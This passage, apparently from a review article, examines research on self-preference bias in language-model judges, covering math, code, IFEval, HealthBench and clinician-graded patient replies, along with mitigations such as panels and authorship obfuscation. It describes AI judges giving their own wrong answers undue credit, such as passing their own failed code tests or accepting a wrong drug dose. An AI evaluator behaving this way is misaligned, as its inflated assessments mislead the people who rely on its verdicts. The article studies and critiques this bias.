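The answers treated as equal may not be equal, though, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold. The baseline also corrects for less than the paper suggests. Each pair of outside answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for the judge's indecision, but not for a preference for bullet points that happens to favour its own answers.

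### Questions with a known right answer

Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and code with tests don't need a panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They focused on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, so that they could separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own right answer, from harmful self-preference, where it picks its own wrong one.

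Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 0.90 in code. Strong models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, a set of competition problems, that answer was right about 97% of the time. On MMLU and code, the figure for the strongest models was between 81% and 89%.

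But when the strong model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered wrongly and the other model answered correctly, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. On both tests, stronger models tended to have higher rates of this harmful self-preference.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another on 1,000 problems where only one of the two is right, and its own is right on 960. It picks its own answer on 940 of those 960 problems and on 34 of the 40 it got wrong. Then 97% of its votes for itself are correct (940 of 974), even though it votes for itself about 86% of the time when its answer is wrong (34 of 40).

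A judge that always chose its own answer without reading anything would do almost as well on the first measure, since 96% of its votes would be justified. A high share of legitimate self-preference therefore doesn't prove that the judge can recognise a good answer. The harmful rate is more informative for anyone who wants a judge to catch errors.

It still doesn't show that authorship is the cause. A model that wrongly puts the dose for a 20 kg child at 450 mg, instead of 300 mg, will then mark 450 mg as right, and it might do the same if another model had written the answer. Comparing harmful rates between strong and weak judges is also unreliable, because each rate covers only the questions that the judge got wrong. The few questions a strong model gets wrong are presumably harder than most of those a weak model gets wrong.

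### Questions the judge also gets wrong

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a baseline to control for this. They argue that a judge is unreliable on questions it can't answer itself, whoever wrote the answers it is judging.

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer, according to a known solution or a panel of models.
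2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to the reference answer.
4. Put that answer in place of the judge's own and repeat the comparison. If several models qualify, average the results.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

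In the dosing example, the judge might have a 60% probability of voting for its own answer of 450 mg over the correct 300 mg. If it also has a 55% probability of voting for another model's wrong answer, only 5 percentage points can be due to self-preference. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is greater than zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of both Chen teams. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with Llama-3.1-70B as the reference model. The results use the answers and panel verdicts released by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues.

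| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own losing answer (%) | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8 | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | +11.9 |

The smallest judge gave about half its vote to losing answers, whether they were its own or another model's, so its DBG score of 41.7 seems to have come from guessing. The larger judges were more accurate overall, but a larger share of their errors favoured their own answers, which reverses the trend in the DBG scores.

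Other results varied widely. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 35.5% but an excess of only 0.3 points, while Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 62.0% and an excess of 19.3 points. Roytburg and colleagues also retested the finding by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. For Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning lowered the excess on MMLU from 12.9 to 10.3 points but raised it on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4 points.

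### What the 51% and the 89.6% mean

According to the abstract, only 51% of "examples" in previous findings stayed statistically significant. These examples seem to be judge-dataset pairs, not single questions, since 28 of the 54 pairs in the main results table are significant. Across those 28, the excess averages about 10 points and ranges from 1 to 23.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes its 89.6% figure in conflicting ways. The abstract describes the significant half as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which would mean most of the effect survived. According to the lay summary on the conference's page, 89.6% of reported instances lack the sign of true self-preference. The introduction instead attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and the conclusion puts the remaining 10.4% above the baseline.

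The results table supports the introduction. For each combination, it gives the relative drop from the original rate to the excess. On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-72B falls from 62.0 to 19.3, a drop of 69%. The average drop is 89.6% across 50 combinations, leaving out four from two sets of news summaries. This figure is the average fall in the measured rate, not the share of judges or verdicts that are free of self-preference.

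Even when read correctly, the number exaggerates the effect. A judge that chose by coin toss would start at 50% and drop to zero, which would count as a 100% reduction even though the judge never favoured its own answers. Some drops exceed 100% because the judge voted for its own losing answers less often than for other models'. In the average, these judges offset others that do favour themselves. Capping every drop at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

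An excess can also lose significance because there are too few cases. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 just missed significance with 29 cases, while Llama-3.1-8B's excess of only 1.0 point on code was significant with 107.

The method depends on the substitute answer being about as bad as the judge's own. Both lost to the reference answer, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. A strong judge's losing answers probably lost narrowly. If the substitutes come from weaker models, even a fair judge would vote for its own answers more often, and the excess would grow with the judge's size, as it does in the table. Substitutes that are better than the judge's own answers would cause the opposite error. This may explain why GPT-4 had an excess of −22.8 points on one set of news summaries, where the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

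Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. This is reassuring about the averages, but it is weaker evidence about individual free-text answers, where "worse than the reference" can mean anything from clumsy to dangerous.

### What survives

The strictest test in these studies is in an appendix to the same paper. On the tasks with known answers, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. If the judge wrongly answered 450 mg, so did the substitute, and only the working and wording differed. A mistaken belief about the dose therefore could not explain a preference for either answer.

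Eight of the 11 judges had an average excess of zero or below across mathematics, MMLU and code. The other three were Llama-3.3-70B at 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B at 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9, each with a standard error of about 2.5. These three are among the largest models in the test, but the similarly large Llama-3.1-70B was slightly below zero.

A sceptic could fairly call this weak evidence that judges favour their own answers. Most judges showed no such preference, and the three exceptions may have been responding to clearer working. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that other flaws in the experiments might explain the remaining effect.

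A more recent study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found almost no self-preference on average. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rated their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own choices 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after correcting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

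That average may hide judges that lean in opposite directions, since an analysis of all ten found large differences between them. The design also removes the models' own prose. If judges favour their own answers because of how they are written, this experiment couldn't detect it. (When Chae and colleagues labelled a set of choices "your own selection" instead of attributing it to another language model, ratings rose by 0.43 points whoever had made it. A test of self-preference therefore has to hide the author.)

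The best reply to the sceptic comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the team computed

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own author.

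A rank of 1 is best, so a positive value means that the model that wrote the answer ranked it higher than the other judges did. Every judge ranks the same text, so writing a better answer does not in itself raise a model's value. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

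Guessing can't easily produce this result. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers in the middle on average, so a weak model would appear to overrate itself and a strong one to underrate itself. Here all the models, strong and weak, showed positive self-preference. Recent models also seem to favour themselves when they mark yes-or-no criteria, according to Pombal and colleagues.

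But the medical study doesn't rule out that the same beliefs may shape both a model's answers and its scores. A model that treats a full list of drug interactions as part of a good answer will write such a list and reward it, and it might reward the same list from any author. The other judges are also models, so when a model ranks its own answer higher than they do, it could occasionally be right. Testing this would require physicians' verdicts on the answers, and substitute answers that make the same clinical mistake as the judge's own.

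The dispute is therefore mostly about the cause. If a judge approves a wrong dose because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, Roytburg and colleagues would not count that as self-preference, but the patient would still get the wrong dose.

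## Self-preference when the judge uses a rubric

Pombal and colleagues found that precise criteria don't remove self-preference, even though a criterion such as "The reply contains no commas" leaves almost nothing to the judge's taste, unlike an instruction such as "choose the better answer". The effect ranges from very large to none at all, depending on the judge and the task.

The researchers used 12 models, each as both generator and judge: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions about the form of the answer, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The researchers used 177 of them, with 5,685 tests, and treated each test as a pass-or-fail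 criterion. The third benchmark is HealthBench.

### The overestimation ratio

The measure compares two error rates:

ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes.

"Unrelated" models are those from other families. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 of every 100 criteria that its own answers fail, and 15 of every 100 that unrelated models' answers fail. Its ratio is 30 divided by 15, or 2. A judge that wrongly passes 60 of every 100 failed criteria, whoever wrote the answer, makes more errors but has a ratio of 1.

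The table shows seven of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Own failed tests passed (%) | Unrelated models' failed tests passed (%) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8 | 13.0 | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
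| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7 | 61.5 | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5 had by far the highest, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high largely because it made very few mistakes about other models' code. If it had wrongly passed 4% of their failed tests instead of 1.9%, the ratio would have dropped to about 9.5, with no change in how it judged its own code.

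A judge with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 12B showed no self-preference, but it marked about 60% of failed tests as passed, regardless of source. Qwen 3 235B rarely passed faulty code, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct, mostly because it rejected code that worked.

The interval around 20.15 is probably too narrow because it treats every verdict as independent evidence. Each problem has about 32 tests, and one faulty program can fail many of them. GPT-5's 337 failed tests may therefore come from fairly few programs, and a single misreading could produce many wrong verdicts.

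On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen 3 235B (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08) were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. GPT-5's own answers failed only 32 criteria, and as the judge it wrongly marked seven of those as passed. Two fewer mistakes would have lowered the ratio to about 1.05.

### Are GPT-5's own errors harder to spot?

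Roytburg and colleagues argued that a judge may pass its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, not because it wrote the answer. Strong programmers also tend to make subtle mistakes. If GPT-5's faulty code fails only in rare cases, while a weaker model's fails in obvious ways, even an impartial judge would pass more of GPT-5's faulty code.

Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the programs by difficulty, measured as the share of correct verdicts across all 12 judges, and recalculating the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where the judges were right 50% to 60% of the time, 14.7 at 60% to 70%, 7.4 at 70% to 80%, and zero at 80% to 90%. Difficulty seems to explain some of the original ratio of 20, but far from all of it. The result for GPT-OSS-120B is less clear, because its ratios in the two hardest of these groups were 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly above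 1.

A second check used only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, so the intervals are wide, but all are well above 1.

This still isn't a perfect match, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. One might crash immediately, while the other mishandles an unusual input. GPT-5 might also have misread the problem in the same way when writing its program and when judging it, and neither check can distinguish that from self-preference.

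### What a panel changed

The team then replaced the single judge with a panel of five, one from each family, and took the majority verdict. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code, from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and from 1.34 to 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick's. On IFEval, most ratios also fell, but none of the changes was statistically clear.

The remaining 4.18 also reflects the votes of judges from other companies. A majority of five needs three votes, so whenever the panel passed a failed test, at least two judges besides GPT-5 had passed it. GPT-5's errors must therefore be harder to spot than most, and part of the original ratio reflects that rather than self-preference.

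Judges also share mistakes, which limits how much a panel can help. On LiveCodeBench tests that every generator had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The correct verdict on all these tests was "fail", so the extra agreement means the judges tended to pass the same faulty code.

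Pombal and colleagues' regression doesn't really support their suggestion that including accurate judges is the main way to make a panel less biased. It covers 2,497 possible panels, but it predicts the average ratio of the individual members, not the ratio of the panel's combined verdict. More accurate members have higher ratios in the regression, as one would expect with GPT-5 among them.

### Rubrics compared with other formats

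On IFEval, nine of the judges received the same criteria in different formats. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubric scoring, possibly because a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it sees it next to another. Direct scoring, in which the judge reported the fraction of criteria met, was about as good as checking the criteria separately. The test left out GPT-5 and both Claude models because of the cost, so it doesn't cover the judge with the highest ratios.

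Checking one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than checking the whole list at once. But batching the criteria reduces accuracy, as described earlier.

When a judge using a rubric overrated one of its own losing answers on IFEval, the result was a tie rather than a win in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge. A system that uses these scores to select an answer can still return the worse one when there is a tie.

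### HealthBench

Programs can't check medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of a panel of five models as the reference: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, and the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the test. A judge makes an error here when it gives an answer credit that the panel withheld, either by marking a good point as met or by overlooking a mistake.

They also measured the effect in points on HealthBench's 100-point scale. For judge *j* and generator *g*,

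bonus = (judge's score for *g* − panel's score for *g*) − the judge's average difference from the panel across all generators.

The second part removes the judge's general leniency.

| Judge | Undue credit, own answers (%) | Undue credit, unrelated models (%) | Ratio | Bonus for itself (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.54 | +4.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 1.16 | +10.90 |
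| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 | −1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.93 | +1.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0 | 24.1 | 0.71 | −0.19 |

GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but Gemma 3 4B gave itself more than twice as many extra points. Gemma made so many errors that a modest relative increase amounted to 7.7 extra errors per 100 opportunities, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5. The ratio and the score can even differ in direction, as they do for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the ratio counts only undue credit, while the score also depends on the credit a judge wrongly withholds and on each criterion's weight.

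Six of the 12 judges had a ratio of 1 or less on HealthBench, and five gave themselves a negative bonus. Only some judges favoured themselves, although the paper describes a clear pattern of judges doing so.

A bonus of 4.6 points wouldn't have changed GPT-5's place in this group, because the panel gave it 71 points, eight more than the next model. But the next three models were two or three points apart, so a bonus of that size could easily reorder them.

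Some of the bonuses may also have causes other than self-preference. Six other judges, four of them from outside the Gemma family, gave Gemma 3 4B between 3 and 5 extra points for the same answers. The bonus it gave itself, nearly 11 points, is much larger but probably isn't all self-preference.

### A reference made of models

Using a panel's majority verdict as the reference can hide self-preference. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly marks the criterion "warns about a drug interaction" as met for one of its own replies, and the other four members split evenly. Sonnet's vote makes it three to two, so "met" becomes the reference verdict and Sonnet's error is counted as correct.

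To measure this effect, the team recalculated each judge's ratio with a panel that excluded the judge's whole model family. The ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5, while the others barely changed. GPT-OSS-120B had looked perfectly impartial partly because its own votes counted toward the reference.

The panel could also exaggerate the bias. After the correction for leniency, two of its members, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, scored GPT-5's answers 7.5 and 3.3 points lower than the panel's verdict would suggest, while the two Claude judges gave GPT-5 one or two extra points. If the weaker members missed strengths in GPT-5's answers, GPT-5 deserved some of the extra points it gave itself. The judges compared with physicians on HealthBench's own test had F1 scores of only 0.61 to 0.68, so such mistakes could be common. Physicians didn't grade the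 answers in this experiment, so it is unknown how much of the 4.6 points GPT-5 deserved.

### The most exposed medical criteria

Pombal and colleagues also looked for the kinds of criteria on which judges were most likely to give their own answers undue credit. They fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts from 400 HealthBench conversations, correcting for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty.

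The odds ratio for each kind of criterion shows how much more the odds of undue credit rise when the judge wrote the answer than they do for a baseline criterion. The last column illustrates this with a judge that gives unrelated models undue credit 10% of the time and has no self-preference on baseline criteria. It shows how often that judge would give undue credit to itself.

| Kind of criterion | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Undue credit to itself, if 10% to others |
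|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 (1.1–38) | 42% |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 (1.2–3.9) | 19% |
| Global health | 2.1 (1.1–4.1) | 19% |
| Complex responses | 1.5 (1.1–2.0) | 14% |
| Negative criteria | 1.08 (1.01–1.16) | 11% |

The result for emergency referrals is the most worrying for patients. If a model's reply doesn't tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital, the same model may be unusually likely to mark that advice as adequate. But the interval is wide, and its lower end would mean a rise from 10% to less than 12%.

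The estimate for communication is too uncertain to rely on, since the same calculation gives anything from 11% to 81%. It is also for a HealthBench theme that covers things like adapting an answer to the reader's expertise. HealthBench groups criteria about communication quality in a separate category, which showed no more self-preference than accuracy did. These results therefore don't show that judges favour themselves on style but are fair about facts.

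The effect of negative criteria was statistically detectable but tiny. The paper lists them among the main causes of self-preference, but an increase from 10% to 11% matters much less than the differences between judges. The intervals may be slightly too narrow because the method used to calculate them is approximate.

### The same answer, ranked by different judges

Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers, so they needed no reference verdict. The judges first scored each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. They then ranked all eight answers, and the ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

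Self-preference averages 1.22 places but varies widely between judges. In the table, score bias is the judge's score for its own answer minus the other judges' average score for that answer. The win rate is the share of rival answers that the judge ranked below its own.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5 |
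| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, probably because it scores all answers strictly, but it still ranked them above nearly all their rivals. Raw score bias doesn't correct for strictness, so a judge that favors its own answers can appear to underrate them.

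How often a judge prefers its own answers depends on both its bias and the quality of those answers. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put its own answers first, but many of the other judges also put Claude's answers first. Averaging across all eight judges cancels out differences in quality, because every model is both a judge and a competitor. Without self-preference, the average would be about 50%, but it is 65%.

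To test whether the rubric caused the effect, Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked the judges to rank the answers to 100 of the questions by overall quality. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as before. The judges chose the same top answer with and without the rubric 87% of the time.

They conclude that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference, but their rubric was too general to support that. The question "How factually accurate is the response?" leaves the judge to decide what an accurate answer would contain, and a judge would probably consider accuracy without being asked. Removing five broad headings provides little evidence about the effect of a specific criterion such as "Tells the user to call an ambulance now".

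Hiding the models' names from the judges made little difference to self-preference either. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Chae and colleagues had found that the label "your own selection" raised ratings, but a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not have the same effect if the model doesn't connect it with itself.

The bias also varied little by specialty, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. That is about as much variation as we would expect if specialties had been assigned at random, and far less than the variation between judges. The small differences between specialties are consistent with the HealthBench result on emergency referrals, since a specialty such as cardiology includes both emergencies and routine questions.

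### Conversations with simulated patients

The eight models also played the physician in 200 simulated consultations. Mistral Small 3.1, which was not one of the judges, played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four per speaker, and the judges ranked versions cut off after two, four, six and eight turns.

| Turns shown | Average rank bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) |
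| 4 | 0.53 (0.45–0.60) |
| 6 | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) |
| 8 | 0.61 (0.53–0.69) |

The differences between conversation lengths were small enough to be due to chance. Longer conversations did change the quality ranking. Qwen 3.5 122B came first after two turns and last after eight, and the win rate it gave its own conversations fell from 73% to 30%. It still ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did at every length.

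Ansari and colleagues published these results before physicians had finished their blinded review of the answers, so it isn't yet clear how much of each model's higher rating of its own answers was justified. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, so the study can't show how a judge would choose among several of its own answers.

### Replies to patients' messages

One study, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), does include clinicians' verdicts. It used 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Each message had a real reply from the care team and another from a GPT-4-based system with access to the patient's record. Three clinicians graded the replies without knowing their source, and two senior colleagues reviewed the cases where the grades differed widely.

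The clinicians rated the care team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the system's replies higher only for empathy. Four models graded the same replies with the same rubric. The table shows their average scores out of 20.

| Judge | GPT-4 system | Care team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | +1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | +1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | +1.93 |
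| GPT-4 | 17.70 | 19.45 | −1.75 |

Hao and colleagues write that GPT-4 graders gave the highest scores to the GPT-4 system's replies and suggest that the model recognises its own work. However, in the table, whose scores come from a chart caption in the same paper, GPT-4 rated the care team's replies higher. The caption may have the two numbers swapped, but as published it contradicts the text.

The argument for self-preference is weak even if the text is right. Gemini and Llama favoured the system's replies by almost exactly as much as GPT-4o did, although they come from other companies. Because all the judges share this preference, it can't be self-preference and looks more like a general preference for text written by a model.

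Other medical studies don't answer this question either. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) suspected self-preference when GPT-4o's rankings differed from doctors', but didn't test for it. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani (2026) found that verdicts on French medical answers varied with the model that wrote the answers.

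*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero et al., 2026) compared 71 human experts with six model judges and also found that the models favoured AI-written answers. Neither group could reliably tell which answers a model had written, and answer length explained much of the models' preference. Length can't explain the result at the Mayo Clinic, though, where the system's replies averaged 135 words and the care team's 132.

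## Why judges favour their own answers, and what reduces it

A model judge that favours its own answers may recognise them, or it may overrate any text with familiar wording. It may also accept an error, such as a wrong drug dose, because it made the same error when writing the answer. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Disguising the author should help if the judge recognises its own text, but it can't correct a wrong dose.

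### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Recognition here means only that a model can pick out its own text when asked, and doesn't imply a sense of self. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then compared one of its summaries with one by another model or a person, choosing in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

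Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. This correlation alone is weak evidence that recognition causes self-preference, because models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it, even on news articles from a different source. This adds to the evidence from the correlation because the researchers deliberately changed recognition within the same model.

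They also trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths. These copies fell on the same line, so fine-tuning seemed to raise self-preference only when it also raised recognition. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned ones, so better writing didn't explain the self-preference either.

Both tasks in the experiment show the model two summaries and ask it to choose one, so a model trained to choose its own summary may keep doing so when asked which is better. The control tasks can't rule this out, because none of them trained the model to choose its own text. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link, not proof of one.

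### Hiding the author

If recognition causes the bias, disguising the text should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer was an option with a short explanation. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. A third model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of their nine judges.

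| Judge | Correct verdicts, before → after (%) | Recognition of own text, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

Replacing two words with synonyms helped every judge, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The judges' recognition of their own text fell by only one to three points, and Mistral, which improved most, had rarely recognised its own text before the edit. Reduced recognition may therefore not be the only reason the edit worked.

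The edit doesn't seem to have made the answers worse. Human annotators compared 500 answers before and after editing and found no difference in quality, and judges reacted much less to the same edits when neither answer was their own.

A fair test of accuracy must also include the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right. Across both kinds of pair, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, and fell for three. It fell most, by 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown a particularly strong preference for its own wrong answers. The method needs one extra model call per edited answer, and the system has to know which answer the judge wrote. It is also risky in medicine, where replacing a word with a near-synonym, such as "severe" with "serious", can change the meaning.

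Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. They expected the bias to shrink further because both answers were now in the judge's style, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased.

This is probably because the answers still made different claims. In the earlier dosing example, a judge that wrongly treats 450 mg as the correct dose can identify its own answer by that figure, and it will also pick that answer as correct. It is therefore hard to tell whether a judge is recognising an answer by its content or agreeing with it.

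This weakens the case that recognition causes the bias. Among the pairs where the judge was wrong, recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63, but a shared mistaken belief could produce both. The same doubt applies to a result from Pombal and colleagues. When judges rated their own code, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 for programs they identified as theirs and 0.72 for programs they didn't. A judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it agrees with the approach.

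The belief explanation also fits Roytburg and colleagues' argument that a judge may approve a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, because the judge gets the question wrong too. Disguising who wrote the answer cannot remove this part of the bias unless it also changes the advice.

Style may still matter for stronger judges. In a further experiment, Mahbub and Feng attached an explanation the judge wrote to the other model's correct option, and one the other model wrote to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges then became more likely to choose the correct option, while the weaker ones leaned towards the other model's explanation. They interpret this as stronger models preferring their own writing. But the same pattern would appear if every judge chose the better explanation, since stronger models presumably write better ones.

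### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges may overrate predictable text, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. A judge could therefore favour its own answers without recognising them. Wataoka and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive token in a text.

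"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" tested eight model judges on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two replies and a human vote. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It chose the same reply as the human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

To test the role of familiarity, the team grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' verdicts with people's. Four of the six open models tested favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. The team couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so they couldn't test the explanation on it.

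Later evidence fits the familiarity explanation less well. Pombal and colleagues compared nine open judge models' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. If familiarity were the whole cause, the overestimation ratio should have fallen to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, it was still 1.48 on code. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, but this is weak evidence because the nine judges' ratios already averaged about 1 there. The code result isn't decisive either, since outputs in the same quarter can still differ in perplexity.

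The paraphrasing experiment is also hard to explain by familiarity. Rewriting the other model's answer in the judge's words should have made it more familiar and therefore more appealing, but the judges favoured their own answers even more. The synonym experiment fits both explanations, because an unexpected word makes a text harder to recognise and less predictable.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest reducing the bias by using several judges and giving a judge less weight when a reply is unusually predictable to it. They didn't test whether this works or whether it improves accuracy. The method would require token probabilities for every reply, which users of commercial models often can't get.

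### Models trained on the judge's output

Developers often train new models on text from older ones. A medical model might learn from thousands of GPT-4o answers before GPT-4o judges it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges can favour such "student" models. They call this inflation of scores preference leakage. It can occur when the judge itself supplied the training data, when the judge and the model that supplied the data belong to the same family, or when one was built from the other.

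In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned models against each other.

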